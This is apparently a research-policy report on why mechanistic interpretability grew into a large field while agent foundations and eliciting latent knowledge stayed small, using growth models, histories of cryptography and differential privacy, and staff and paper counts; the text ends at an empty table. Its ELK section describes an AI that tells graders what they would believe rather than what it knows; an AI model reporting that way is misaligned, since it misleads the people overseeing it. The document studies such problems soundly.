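# Why mechanistic interpretability reached critical mass and agent foundations and eliciting latent knowledge did not

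## The three research programmes and the idea of critical mass

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue goals that are good for people, and of having sound reasons to believe that they do. The problem arises partly because developers train modern AI systems instead of programming their behaviour directly. Training adjusts a neural network, a large web of simple numerical units, until its outputs score well. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers need not understand the resulting mechanisms, and almost never do. A system may therefore score well for reasons its makers would dislike if they knew them. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) splits the alignment problem into three questions: how to build an agent that reliably pursues the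 goals people give it, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to make sure the agent cooperates while its programmers correct their inevitable mistakes.

Three lines of research on alignment drew serious attention early. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research into what agents, goals and rational reasoning are, and its results are meant to apply to very capable AI. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when its training rewards only what humans would believe. Only mechanistic interpretability became a large field that recruits and trains its own researchers.

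### Mechanistic interpretability

Chris Olah began trying to explain individual neurons through their connections in 2018, and by 2020 he was working on the idea with a small team at the AI company OpenAI. His slides from that year, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, open with the question of whether anyone can reverse engineer a neural network. *Visualizing Weights* (2021), an article from the same project, compares a network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another, to compiled software. A compiler turns code that people can read into machine instructions that they mostly cannot. Weights resemble those instructions, but they were never translated from a readable original.

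Early results were encouraging. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced how a network that classifies photographs builds a car detector from detectors for wheels and windows. The name "mechanistic interpretability" dates from the same year. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, Olah coined it to distinguish this work from the then dominant way of explaining image classifiers, which highlighted the pixels that most affected a decision.

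A finished result would be a usable understanding of a network, which Sharkey and colleagues define as the ability to predict the network's behaviour from knowledge of its mechanisms, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it more precisely. An inspector with that ability could check a system for dangerous reasoning before it did any harm. Sharkey and colleagues concede that the field is far from this goal, but a researcher can complete an explanation of one small mechanism even if no one ever explains the whole network.

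### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is the oldest of the three as an organised programme. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with smarter-than-human AI, published its research agenda in December 2014. According to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), the name dates from 2016, when MIRI retitled the agenda paper to distinguish this agenda from a second one it planned to pursue in parallel.

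Researchers in the programme try to define precisely what it would mean for an agent to reason well and act on its goals. Their questions include how an agent should form beliefs about a world that contains the agent itself, how it should handle a mathematical question it has no time to work out, and on what grounds it could trust a successor more intelligent than itself.

Soares and Fallenstein use the history of chess to explain what success in agent foundations would look like. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised player that searches the tree of possible moves and works back from the outcomes. The full tree is far too large to build, but the idea gave programmers the concepts they needed to explain why a practical shortcut should work. Agent foundations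 aims to do the same for intelligence in general. If it succeeded, it would produce a precise description of the problem that a safe and capable agent has to solve, but engineers would still have to build the agent.

Soares and Fallenstein looked for problems that were tractable, specific to alignment, unsafe to leave to future AI systems, and uncrowded. They left out program verification, which they considered crucial, mainly because an active community already worked on it. This was a sensible use of a small institute's limited effort, but it meant the programme began away from the academics who might have supplied students and reviewers.

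### Eliciting latent knowledge

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021, and that December it published the report that gave ELK its name, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The report starts from a weakness in training by human judgement. Suppose an AI can tell that someone has tampered with a security camera, but the people grading its answers cannot. Training that rewards answers the graders accept may then produce either an AI that tells the truth or one that tells the graders what they would have believed anyway. The two behave alike on every case the graders can check.

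A solution would be a way of training the AI to give the honest answer. Christiano and colleagues wanted a training strategy for which they could think of no counterexample despite trying hard, and even an unlikely counterexample counted, as long as it was possible. They expected experiments to come eventually, after a method had survived every simple case they could imagine. They predicted that within a year they would be well on the way to solving the problem, or at least to understanding what makes it difficult.

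ELK and agent foundations are both conceptual alignment research, meaning alignment research that mainly produces definitions, arguments or theorems. They also share a puzzle. Soares and Fallenstein used the term "ontology identification" for the problem of locating the things people care about, such as diamonds, inside a model of the world that describes everything in other terms. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short announcement of the ELK work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and notes that this is closely related to ontology identification.

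### A method, a subject and a problem

Mechanistic interpretability is a method, agent foundations is a subject and ELK is a single problem, so their growth is hard to compare directly. Every new neural network gives interpretability researchers fresh material, and some of them care more about scientific curiosities or product reliability than about alignment. People working on a single problem move on once somebody solves it or everybody gives up. ELK might therefore have stayed small even if everything had gone well, which would explain some of the difference in size.

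The programmes also overlap. EleutherAI, a research group that works on language models, started its own project on ARC's problem. Its *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes the project as a search for better ways to find out what a trained model believes than asking it. An observer could classify that work as either ELK or interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues list extracting latent knowledge among the aims of mechanistic interpretability, although they mean learning about the world from an AI, whereas ARC wanted to detect when an AI was withholding something.

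Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of "mechanistic interpretability". The strictest covers only research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network, while a broader technical use covers any study of a network's internals. The other two are cultural and refer either to the work of a particular community with roots in AI safety or to all interpretability research. Academics who study language processing were already examining the internals of language models in 2016, and many of them adopted the newer label once the newer community had energy and funding. Part of the growth under that label therefore came from existing researchers adopting it.

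For these reasons, size is a weak basis for comparing the programmes. It is safer to compare researchers' week-to-week work in each one: how they find out whether an idea is good, whether a colleague can take over half the job, and who outside the programme can judge the work's quality.

### What critical mass means

The term "critical mass" comes from nuclear physics, where it means the amount of material needed to sustain a chain reaction. Research policy uses it more loosely, and Kenna and Berche (2011), in *Statistics of statisticians*, observed that people had long used it "without proper definition". Here it means the size above which a field keeps growing without special subsidy and below which it shrinks. In a field above that size, supervisors take on students who become supervisors in turn, and ordinary employers and funders want what the field produces. A smaller field loses people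 faster than it gains them unless somebody pays to keep the numbers up.

No single number of researchers marks critical mass. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015) examined who wrote papers with whom in nine fields, from string theory to influenza research. Each field became one connected community, at widely differing sizes, and the paper links that moment to the arrival of shared questions, concepts and methods. Because it measured collaboration rather than independence from subsidy, its transition is related but not identical to critical mass as defined here, though it does suggest that headcount alone is a poor guide.

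A field can attract a lot of attention without reaching critical mass. In the late 1960s chemists rushed to study polywater, a supposed new form of water. *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature* (Ackermann, 2006) charts the surge in papers and authors and the collapse that followed, with the last publications in 1974. Cold fusion, the 1989 claim of nuclear fusion in tabletop apparatus, rose and declined in a similar way. It attracted hundreds of publications, but *The dynamics of scientific discovery* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2008) found that its researchers never formed a connected community, unlike those in the other fields it examined. Both episodes are good evidence that attention is not enough, but because they began with discoveries that failed to hold up, they don't show what happens to sound ideas that few people notice.

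Funding also makes critical mass hard to judge, because a large field may owe its size to patrons. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving where it does most good, have put millions into mechanistic interpretability. If the alignment community lost faith in the approach, they write, some generous resources could disappear and many researchers might leave, but others would probably continue for as long as there are opaque models to understand. This forecast has not been tested. The field's current size therefore does not prove that it has passed critical mass, though the arrival of academics with their own posts and their own reasons for doing the work is evidence that it has.

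A field can be important without reaching critical mass. Shannon did not need a large field around him to explain how a machine might play chess. Kenna and Berche estimated that a British university group in statistics and operational research needs about nine members to be viable in the long run, while a group in pure mathematics needs two or fewer. These figures should not be read as thresholds for a whole field, because they describe groups inside established disciplines, where a profession supplies recruits. But they do suggest that a small group is not necessarily a weak one. *Academic research groups* (2015) supports this, reporting that several analyses of citation counts found no evidence that a group must pass a threshold size before its research becomes respectable.

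### Four conditions that might explain the difference

Each of the four conditions below could plausibly help a field to grow.

A feedback loop is the cycle from trying an idea to learning whether it worked, and it is tight when the answer is quick and clear. A cook who tastes the soup knows within seconds whether it needs salt, while someone who plants an oak wood may never find out whether the spacing was right. People therefore improve faster at cooking, and beginners can tell sooner whether they have talent for it.

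Decomposability is how far a problem can be split into pieces that people can solve separately and then combine. Translating an encyclopaedia is highly decomposable, for example, because fifty translators can each take an article. When a problem is hard to split, a newcomer may have to attempt the whole of it.

Legibility is how easily outsiders, such as reviewers, hiring committees and funders, can judge the quality of the work. Work that can be ranked by a simple measurement is more legible than work that only a few experts can judge. The outsiders who matter most here are machine learning academics, because they control many of the doctoral places, conference slots and university jobs that make a research career possible.

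Mentorship capacity is the number of newcomers that a field's experienced researchers can train each year. A field with few experienced researchers can train only a few newcomers at a time, however many apply. Research also requires a long apprenticeship. Bettencourt and Kaiser describe a period of training between a person's first contact with a field and their first publication in it.

A programme can meet some of these conditions and not others, as interpretability did in 2020, when its feedback was tolerable but its legibility was poor. Olah and his colleagues could already check their explanations, because anyone who understands a small piece of a network should be able to predict what will change when its weights change. But they admitted that the field had no agreed objects of study, methods or sense of how to evaluate results, and they detected some anxiety among researchers that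 others did not take them very seriously. Interpretability's later acceptance therefore needs explaining, since the programme did not start out with every advantage.

In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a physicist who spent two weeks at ARC describes how the programmes looked to a possible recruit. Interpretability had seemed concrete and approachable from a distance. ELK had made philosophical sense, but the physicist had trouble turning it into experiments on existing models. ARC has since moved to a different agenda, and the physicist found its daily problems "astonishingly concrete". This is one person's account, from someone already well disposed to theory, but it raises the possibility that a theoretical programme can change its daily work without giving up theory.

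The historical question in this comparison is which of the four conditions made the difference, and how much was due to money, timing or the fact that a method can spread further than a problem. Funders and organisers sometimes attempt an engineered critical mass, a deliberate push to get a field past the size at which it can sustain itself, so the practical question is which conditions they could supply to conceptual alignment research. They can pay experienced researchers to teach, but it is much less clear that they can pay for a quick test of whether somebody has the right definition of an agent.

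## How other sciences reached critical mass

A funder who tries to push a small field past critical mass is betting that the field will keep growing once it is larger. Some fields would not keep growing at any size. A toy model with invented numbers shows why.

### A toy model of growth

Suppose a field has *N* mentors, or researchers experienced enough to train others. Each year, every mentor trains *m* newcomers, a fraction *r* of whom become mentors, and a fraction *a* of existing mentors leave for other work. The field gains *m* × *r* × *N* mentors a year and loses *a* × *N*, so it grows when *m* × *r* is greater than *a*.

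If r is fixed, size makes no difference. A field with m × r above a will grow from a handful of people, and a field with m × r below a will shrink from thousands. A critical mass exists only if something improves as the field gets bigger. The likeliest candidate is r, because newcomers are more likely to stay where there are jobs, collaborators and reviewers who know the subject. A simple formula for this is

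r = r0 × N / (N + K)

where r0 is the chance a newcomer would have in an enormous field, and K is the number of mentors at which the chance reaches half of r0.

Let m = 3, r0 = 0.1, K = 20 and a = 0.15. Gains equal losses when 0.3 × N / (N + 20) = 0.15, so N = 20. A field of 10 mentors therefore shrinks and a field of 40 grows, even though the people in both are equally able and hardworking.

| Mentors (N) | Newcomers per mentor (m) | Share who become mentors (r) | New mentors a year | Leavers a year | Net change |
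|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 3.3% | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 20 | 3 | 5.0% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 40 | 3 | 6.7% | 8.0 | 6.0 | +2.0 |
| 40 | 1 | 6.7% | 2.7 | 6.0 | −3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 9.8% | 98 | 150 | −52 |

In the last two rows, each mentor can train only one newcomer a year. However large the field, m × r cannot exceed 0.1, which is less than the departure rate of 0.15. The field therefore has no threshold, and it would shrink from the first year even if a funder seeded it with a thousand mentors.

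A field that is too small needs a different remedy from one that cannot sustain itself at any size. Adding fifteen mentors to the field of 10 in the first row would take it to 25, where it would begin to grow slowly without further help. Adding fifteen mentors to a field with m = 1 would only postpone its decline, and the funder would have to keep paying or change m, r0 or a. The threshold, a × K / (m × r0 − a), is sensitive to these numbers. Cutting m from 3 to 2 raises it from 20 mentors to 60, and at m = 1.5 no field is large enough to grow. With m at 3, persuading more people to stay, so that a falls from 0.15 to 0.10, halves the threshold to 10.

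Of the four conditions from the previous section, mentorship capacity is m in the model. Tight feedback loops and decomposable problems probably raise m, since a mentor can supervise more people when each has a separate task and can tell whether it is going well. Legibility raises r0, because employers who can judge the work can hire the people who do it.

An r0 of 0.1 could be realistic. *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* gives an "academic reproductive number" for each branch of engineering, which is roughly the number of new doctorates for every tenure-track opening. Between 2006 and 2021 it averaged 2.5 in architectural engineering and 17.3 in environmental engineering, so a graduate's chance of a post was about 40% in the first field and 6% in the second. But those are mature disciplines with a fairly stable number of posts, while a new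 field may have a low r because hardly any posts exist yet. The model also leaves out the years of training before a newcomer can teach and any limit on how large a field can get. Training figures for the alignment programmes come later in the report.

### Whether size helps

The toy model has a threshold only because larger fields are better places to start a career. There is some evidence that size also improves the work of single research groups. In *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, Kenna and Berche (2010) used the grades that expert panels gave to British university research in 2008. Across 45 applied mathematics groups, quality per person rose with group size up to about 12 people and then rose much more slowly. They attribute this pattern to conversation between group members. A group of N people contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of possible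 exchanges grows faster than the headcount, and each added researcher makes the others more productive. This continues until nobody can keep up with everybody else and the group splits into smaller circles.

Kenna and Berche set the critical mass at half the breakpoint. This gives about 6 people in applied mathematics, 13 in physics and 18 in chemistry, though the chemistry figure is very uncertain. Pure mathematics, with a figure of two or fewer, showed no breakpoint. Experimental work alone doesn't explain why some fields need more colleagues than others, because English language and literature came out at 16, above physics, and philosophy and theology at between 9 and 10.

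Critical mass, defined as half the breakpoint, is the size above which adding a post to a group does more for the discipline than adding one to a large group. That is useful to a funder, but Kenna and Berche used a single assessment and did not observe small groups dying out. Computer science, the discipline closest to AI alignment, had three equally plausible breakpoints, which put its critical mass at about 6, 16 or 25. Kenna and Berche left out engineering because they saw no clear pattern. Good groups also attract money and staff, so quality may cause size. They reply that size should then keep rising with quality up to the top grade, without a break. Quality is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but it could still explain a good part of it.

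Larger-scale evidence counts against a threshold. *Scale-free growth in regional scientific capacity building explains long-term scientific dominance* (Servedio, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) traced where scientists moved in semiconductor, embryonic stem cell and Internet research. The semiconductor data alone covered about two million researchers in 1,633 regions. A region with twice as many scientists as another was about 1.7 to 1.8 times as likely to attract the next one, and this advantage grew smoothly, with no size at which a region suddenly took off. Regions that started early usually stayed ahead, although Chinese regions entered semiconductor research late and overtook California in 2007 after heavy state investment.

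This fits poorly with the toy model, in which a small field that doubles its mentors gains almost four times as many recruits. Two differences make the conflict less serious. A region can hire people whom other regions trained, whereas a whole field has to train its own. And Servedio and colleagues counted arrivals but not departures, so they would have missed a region that was losing scientists faster than it gained them. Still, anyone who claims that a field has a critical mass should show where the increasing returns come from.

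### How ideas recruit people

*Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues, 2008) adapts a model of epidemics to follow six whole fields from their early years. Researchers start out "susceptible" to an idea, become "exposed" when they begin to learn it, become "infectious" when they publish on it and can teach it, and "recover" when they stop publishing about it. The exposed stage, when researchers are training, lasted between 1.4 and 5 years in the fitted models. The contact rate measures how effectively active researchers pass the idea on, and the reproductive number is how many people each of them recruits while active. The toy model's equivalent of the reproductive number is m × r / a, which is 0.67 for the field of 10 mentors and 1.33 for the field of 40.

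| Field | Mainly | Contact rate | Reproductive number | Output exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | Theory | 13.4 | 64 | 1.28 |
| Cosmic strings | Theory | 4.5 | 2.6 | 1.13 |
| Quantum computing | Both | 3.8 | 3.2 | 1.37 (after take-off) |
| H5N1 influenza | Both | 1.5 | 2.4 | 0.87 |
| Carbon nanotubes | Experiment | 1.0 | 9.7 | 1.32 |
| Prions and scrapie | Experiment | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.78 |

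An output exponent above 1 means new papers grew faster than new authors. For example, when the number of new authors in carbon nanotubes doubled, the number of new papers multiplied by about 2.5.

The two purely theoretical fields had the highest contact rates and the two most experimental fields the lowest. Bettencourt and colleagues suggest that a person can learn a pencil-and-paper technique more easily than how to build and run a laboratory. If so, theory has an advantage in recruitment. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. They note that the fit for inflation depends little on its contact rate, so its figure of 13.4 is weak evidence. Without inflation, the only theoretical field left is cosmic strings, which is just slightly ahead of quantum computing. Both theoretical fields also drew on a narrow pool of physicists who already shared the necessary mathematics, and theorists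 in a new subject usually have no such pool.

The epidemic model has no critical size in the sense used here, because each active researcher's ability to recruit does not depend on how many others there are. A field with a high enough reproductive number can therefore start from a few people. The model still fitted all six fields well, which suggests that a field's ability to replace its own members matters more than its starting headcount. However, all six fields had already grown, so the study was unlikely to find a reproductive number below 1.

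Quantum computing was the one case that Bettencourt and colleagues had to treat differently. Researchers had discussed the idea since the late 1960s, but the field stayed small for more than twenty years, and the model could match its history only if the supply of recruits started in 1990. Growth accelerated in the mid-1990s, when Peter Shor and Lov Grover each found an algorithm that would give a quantum computer an advantage on a specific task, and physicists carried out the first demonstrations. An important conceptual field can evidently spend decades below self-sustaining size and then recover. The theoretical algorithms and the experimental demonstrations came too close together to show which mattered more.

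Bettencourt and Kaiser saw fields join into one community of co-authors at sizes ranging from 18 authors for H5N1 influenza, through 114 for inflation and 915 for string theory, to 6,285 for sustainability science. Citron and Way (2018), in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, ran a wider test on 189,000 papers in condensed matter physics, which they sorted by computer into 50 topics. Only 22 topics changed fully from scattered groups to a dense community, though several more did so in a second database with better coverage of experimental work. When Citron and Way let a link lapse after two or five years without a new joint paper, some of the large communities formed slowly or not at all. They warn that a well-established field may never form a dense community because its research groups seldom write papers together. A theoretical field whose members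 work alone could therefore be healthy and still look fragmented by this measure.

### What makes a field easy to join

The sociologist Richard Whitley proposed in 1984 that fields differ in task uncertainty and mutual dependence. Task uncertainty is how hard it is to predict whether work will produce a result and how colleagues will interpret it. Mutual dependence is how much researchers need one another's findings, methods and approval. *Scientific fields as epistemic regimes* (Gläser, Laudel and colleagues, 2018) starts from Whitley's scheme and develops its own framework for comparing fields.

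Whitley's terms help explain why some fields can train many people at once. When task uncertainty is low, a supervisor can give a student a project that will probably work, and an outside examiner can tell whether it did. When mutual dependence is high, other people use the student's result as part of their own work. Low uncertainty is therefore close to a tight feedback loop plus legibility, and high dependence makes decomposability useful, since separate pieces are worth little unless people combine them. The scheme leaves open which way causation runs, because a field's tasks may have become predictable only after it grew and thousands of people worked out the methods.

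Randall Collins, another sociologist, asked in 1994 why the natural sciences have a fast-moving research front with broad agreement behind it, a pattern he called rapid-discovery science. His answer was research technology. Researchers develop instruments such as telescopes and particle accelerators by modifying earlier ones, and these modifications reliably produce new phenomena. Arguing over old results then brings less prestige than moving on to new ones. Collins rejected evidence collection as the explanation because people did empirical research long before the pattern began in the seventeenth century, and social scientists collect plenty of evidence without their fields developing the pattern.

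If Collins is right, experiments alone won't make a field grow quickly. It also needs a tool that keeps producing new things to study, though the tool need not be a machine. The blog Gruntled Center (2007), summarising Collins's account of the scientific revolution, describes an earlier revolution in mathematics driven by new notation. Good notation is something like an instrument, because people can apply it mechanically to problems its inventor never considered. Collins's thesis is a broad historical generalisation, and one could call almost any success a research technology in hindsight. It is still useful for asking whether a theoretical programme's methods regularly give newcomers something new to work on.

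Scott Frickel and Neil Gross put much less weight on the nature of the work. Their theory of scientific and intellectual movements (2005) treats a new research programme as something like a political campaign against an established way of thinking. *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser 2014), an interview for MIRI's website, sets out the theory's four propositions. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people are unhappy with the field's direction, and more likely to succeed when it has access to money, jobs and prestige. It also does better when it has places where members can spend sustained time with possible recruits, and when it relates its ideas to concerns people in the field already have. Frickel thinks scientists are largely mistaken to believe that the best new ideas drive science. He argues that good ideas are necessary, but that the ones that win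 also have champions who build alliances.

This explanation is a serious rival to those based on feedback and decomposability, since two equally tractable programmes could fare differently if only one had influential supporters. But the evidence for it is weak. Frickel and Gross worked from case studies, which Frickel told Muehlhauser do not, by design, produce general conclusions. Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) credits Frickel and Gross with attending to failed movements, but objects that "general theory" is too grand a name for a list of helpful conditions with few concrete mechanisms. It is also hard to imagine a successful movement that would count against the claim that resources help.

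### Modern cryptography

Cryptography and differential privacy are theoretical fields that grew large, so they are a good test of the claim that a field needs experiments. For most of the history of cryptography, the older of the two, people judged a cipher by whether anybody had broken it. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published an encryption system based on the difficulty of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given target, and in 1982 Adi Shamir broke its basic version. Designers learned that the scheme was insecure, but they had no general account of what a secure scheme would have to do.

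In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, then doctoral students at Berkeley, supplied a definition of security that amounts to a game. An attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them picked at random, and has to guess which it is. The scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than tossing a coin. In a public-key system anyone can encrypt, so if the same message always produced the same ciphertext, the attacker could encrypt both messages and compare. To meet the definition, public-key encryption therefore has to include some randomness, which the original version of the RSA system lacked.

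Goldwasser and Micali also built a scheme and proved that it met the definition, provided that a certain problem in number theory is hard. They proved this by reduction, showing that anyone who could win the game could use the same method to solve the number theory problem. Reductions don't prove that the underlying problems are hard, but they let cryptographers rely on a few well-studied problems instead of having to assess each new scheme from scratch.

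Reductions let researchers divide cryptography into separate problems. One researcher could look for a weaker assumption, another could design a faster scheme from the same assumption, and a third could define security for a different task, such as digital signatures. By about 1990, results from several groups had established that secret-key encryption and digital signatures both follow from one assumption, that some function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. A doctoral student could add one result to this work without understanding all of it.

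Attacks tested cryptographers' definitions of security. By 1991 theorists had defined security against an attacker who can submit ciphertexts of their own and see how they decrypt. Many engineers thought this definition too demanding to matter. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher used the error messages from web servers to decrypt protected traffic with roughly a million such submissions, and the definition soon became standard. Published proofs were good evidence of security, but they could mislead specialists for years. In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published a widely used method of preparing messages for RSA, and about six years later Victor Shoup found that their proof did not establish the level of security that people had assumed. Other cryptographers soon repaired the proof for RSA.

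The field also had a place within the theory of computation. Goldwasser and Micali's supervisor, Manuel Blum, was an established theorist in that subject, and they presented their work at one of its leading conferences. Both then took posts at MIT, where Micali supervised Bellare and Rogaway. Conference committees still rejected early versions of Goldwasser and Micali's paper with Charles Rackoff several times. The paper was on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing why it is true. But the committee members could follow the paper's proofs, and they eventually accepted it in 1985.

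### Differential privacy

Differential privacy followed a similar course, though its subject was harder to define. Organisations that publish statistics want to reveal facts about a population without revealing facts about anyone in it. They traditionally removed names, but this failed repeatedly. In the late 1990s Latanya Sweeney identified the governor of Massachusetts in supposedly anonymous hospital records by matching them against a list of voters. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved more generally that anyone who can ask a database enough questions and get sufficiently accurate answers can reconstruct nearly all of it.

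In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith proposed a definition that does not depend on guessing what an attacker already knows. Take two databases, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. A method M of answering questions is differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

The number ε sets the strength of the guarantee. With ε = 0.1, including your record can make any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely. The simplest way to achieve this is to add random noise. One person can change a count, such as the number of people with a disease, by at most 1, so noise with a typical size of 1/ε is enough. For ε = 0.1 the noise is around 10, which hardly matters in a count of a million but makes a count of twelve useless.

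The definition spread partly because it composes. If an agency runs ten analyses with ε = 0.1 each, the total privacy loss is at most ε = 1. People can therefore design parts of a system independently and add up the privacy losses. A popular earlier standard required every record to look like several others, but two releases that each met it could expose somebody when combined.

Differential privacy also quickly attracted researchers and organizations that could use it. The 2006 paper appeared at a conference on the theory of cryptography, where the audience already understood definitions of this kind, and statisticians and machine learning researchers soon began working on the problem. The US Census Bureau used the idea in a public map of commuting in 2008, and Google and Apple later adopted versions of it. But no theorem determines what value of ε is acceptable, and data users disputed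 the Census Bureau's decision to add noise to the 2020 census.

### What took the place of experiments

Neither field began with laboratory work, so a research programme can reach critical mass without experiments. Definitions, reductions and attacks served many of the purposes that experiments serve in other fields. Definitions lowered what Whitley calls task uncertainty, because researchers could agree on whether somebody had met them. Reductions and composition raised mutual dependence by letting one person's result become part of another's. Together, these methods also worked rather like what Collins calls a research technology, since a student could apply them to a new task and expect to find something.

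The attacks are the most useful part of this history to compare with conceptual alignment research. When Shamir broke a cipher or Sweeney identified a governor, nobody could reasonably deny that something had gone wrong. Such attacks are very close to experiments, even when they take only a pencil, because they test an idea against a case its author did not control. They also exposed harms that older definitions allowed. The two fields therefore show that theorists don't need a laboratory, though they may still need some way to be shown plainly wrong. Agent foundations also has proofs, but a proof can show only that a conclusion follows from a definition, not that the definition describes the right thing. The search for counterexamples to ELK proposals is more like cryptanalysis, though in cryptography outsiders could usually check that an attack worked.

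Both fields also had paying users early on. Banks needed encryption and statistical agencies were legally required to protect respondents' privacy, so r0 was high for reasons that had little to do with the fields' methods.

### The trouble with choosing winners

People write about cryptography and differential privacy because these fields succeeded, so it is risky to copy whatever they have in common. Suppose a hundred theoretical programmes begin, and ninety of them start from precise definitions. Nine of those ninety succeed, as does one of the other ten. Somebody who studied only the ten successes would find that nine started from precise definitions and might conclude that the definitions explained the success, even though the success rate was one in ten with or without them.

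The two cases are not independent either. Dwork was already a distinguished cryptographer, and she and her colleagues brought cryptography's style of definition to differential privacy. Differential privacy is therefore better evidence that researchers from an existing theoretical field can start a second one than that a new group can start one from nothing.

Failed theoretical fields are a useful check, because some had much of what cryptography had. In the 1970s catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics about sudden changes in smoothly varying systems, had exact definitions, a celebrated theorem by René Thom and supporters in good university posts. Christopher Zeeman and others applied it to subjects as different as stock market crashes and prison riots. Critics argued that many of these applications rested on arbitrary choices, and the enthusiasm faded, although the mathematics is sound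 and survives. Possibly this happened because the field had no equivalent of an attack on a cryptographic scheme. A researcher whose model of a riot fitted badly could choose different variables and try again.

Fast feedback helps a field grow only if the results are encouraging. Experimental fields also fail, often faster, as polywater research did in the episode Ackermann charted. In cosmology, precise measurements of the early universe favoured inflation over the rival theory of cosmic strings, so fewer new researchers took up cosmic strings.

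A better test would pick programmes before anyone knew how they would turn out and follow all of them. Frickel has asked for something similar, with explicit comparisons across disciplines and over long periods. The three alignment programmes come closer to this test than cryptography does, because two of them did not grow. But with only three cases, which also differ in founders, budgets and starting dates, counting alone can't separate the four conditions.

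## Counts of researchers and papers

Interpretability is larger than conceptual alignment research on every available count, but estimates of the ratio range from about 3:1 to more than 20:1. The ratio depends on whether one counts staff or papers, and on how one classifies a few organisations. ELK is the hardest of the three programmes to measure, because most of the people now working on it are counted as interpretability researchers.

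### Staff at safety organisations

A survey from September 2025 lists 70 organisations that do technical AI safety research and estimates the staff of each in full-time equivalents (FTEs). The compiler found the organisations partly with an AI search tool and estimated staff numbers from their websites. The survey assigns each organisation to one category, so all its staff count towards one kind of research.

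| Category in the survey | Organisations and FTEs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Anthropic 40, Goodfire 29, Transluce 15, David Bau's group 12, Timaeus 8, Max Tegmark's group 5, Tilde 5, Guide Labs 4, Decode Research 2, Simplex 2 | 122 |
| Agent foundations, active | Dovetail Research 5, CORAL 2, Orthogonal 1 | 8 |
| Agent foundations, closed in 2024 | MIRI 10 | 10 |
| Theoretical AI safety research | Alignment Research Center 4 | 4 |

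Interpretability therefore has about a fifth of the 620 FTEs at active organisations, and agent foundations has just over 1%. MIRI still exists, and the compiler's separate list of non-technical organisations also includes it, as an advocacy group with five staff.

The largest entry is the most doubtful, because the compiler labelled all 40 people at Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, as interpretability staff. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists thirteen safety teams there, and only one is called interpretability. The survey also undercounts interpretability staff at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Both have interpretability teams, but the survey puts their combined 45 FTEs in other categories.

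Timaeus and Simplex could also go on either side, since both grew out of theoretical work. If we leave out Anthropic and count these two groups as conceptual research, along with the Alignment Research Center, interpretability has 72 FTEs and conceptual research has 22, a ratio of about three to one. Leaving out Anthropic is an extreme assumption, because it certainly employs many interpretability researchers, but the result shows that interpretability's lead doesn't depend on how one or two groups are classified.

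A reader who works on technical safety at a university objected that the survey counts only people at safety organisations, and the compiler agreed. The survey would not include a doctoral student who studies the internals of language models in an ordinary computer science department, or a philosopher who works on decision theory. There are probably more such students than such philosophers, so the survey may well understate interpretability's lead. It also contains clear errors, such as listing one organisation twice with different staff numbers.

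All ten interpretability organisations were founded in 2021 or later, and the six founded in 2024 have 57 of the 122 FTEs. The compiler fits a growth rate of 21% a year to the staff of the whole technical field. However, the survey has only one staff estimate for each organisation, so this rate reflects when organisations opened and closed but omits any hiring in between.

### Papers at machine learning conferences

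A 2026 dataset covers the 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences, accepted between 2019 and the summer of 2026. A language model screened every title and abstract, identified 2,328 papers on AI safety and sorted them into 17 subdomains. Interpretability was the largest subdomain, with 657 papers, while agent foundations had 27.

The number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 744 in 2025. Growth in the conferences explains little of this increase, since the total number of accepted papers rose from 2,701 to 12,249 over the same period. Adversarial robustness, research on making models withstand inputs designed to fool them, was the largest subdomain until 2022. Interpretability overtook it in 2023.

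*Whose Safety?* (2026) gives yearly shares from a separate classification of papers. Between 2020 and 2025, interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% of safety papers to 32.5%, as research on attacking and constraining language models expanded. Agent foundations fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, and *Whose Safety?* describes it as having almost disappeared. However, the 2020 percentages match 19 and 6 papers out of only 34, and *Whose Safety?* warns that shares are unstable in any year with fewer than 50 papers.

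When the total is growing, the number of papers can also stay steady or rise even as their share falls. The table below applies these shares to the yearly totals from the conference dataset.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
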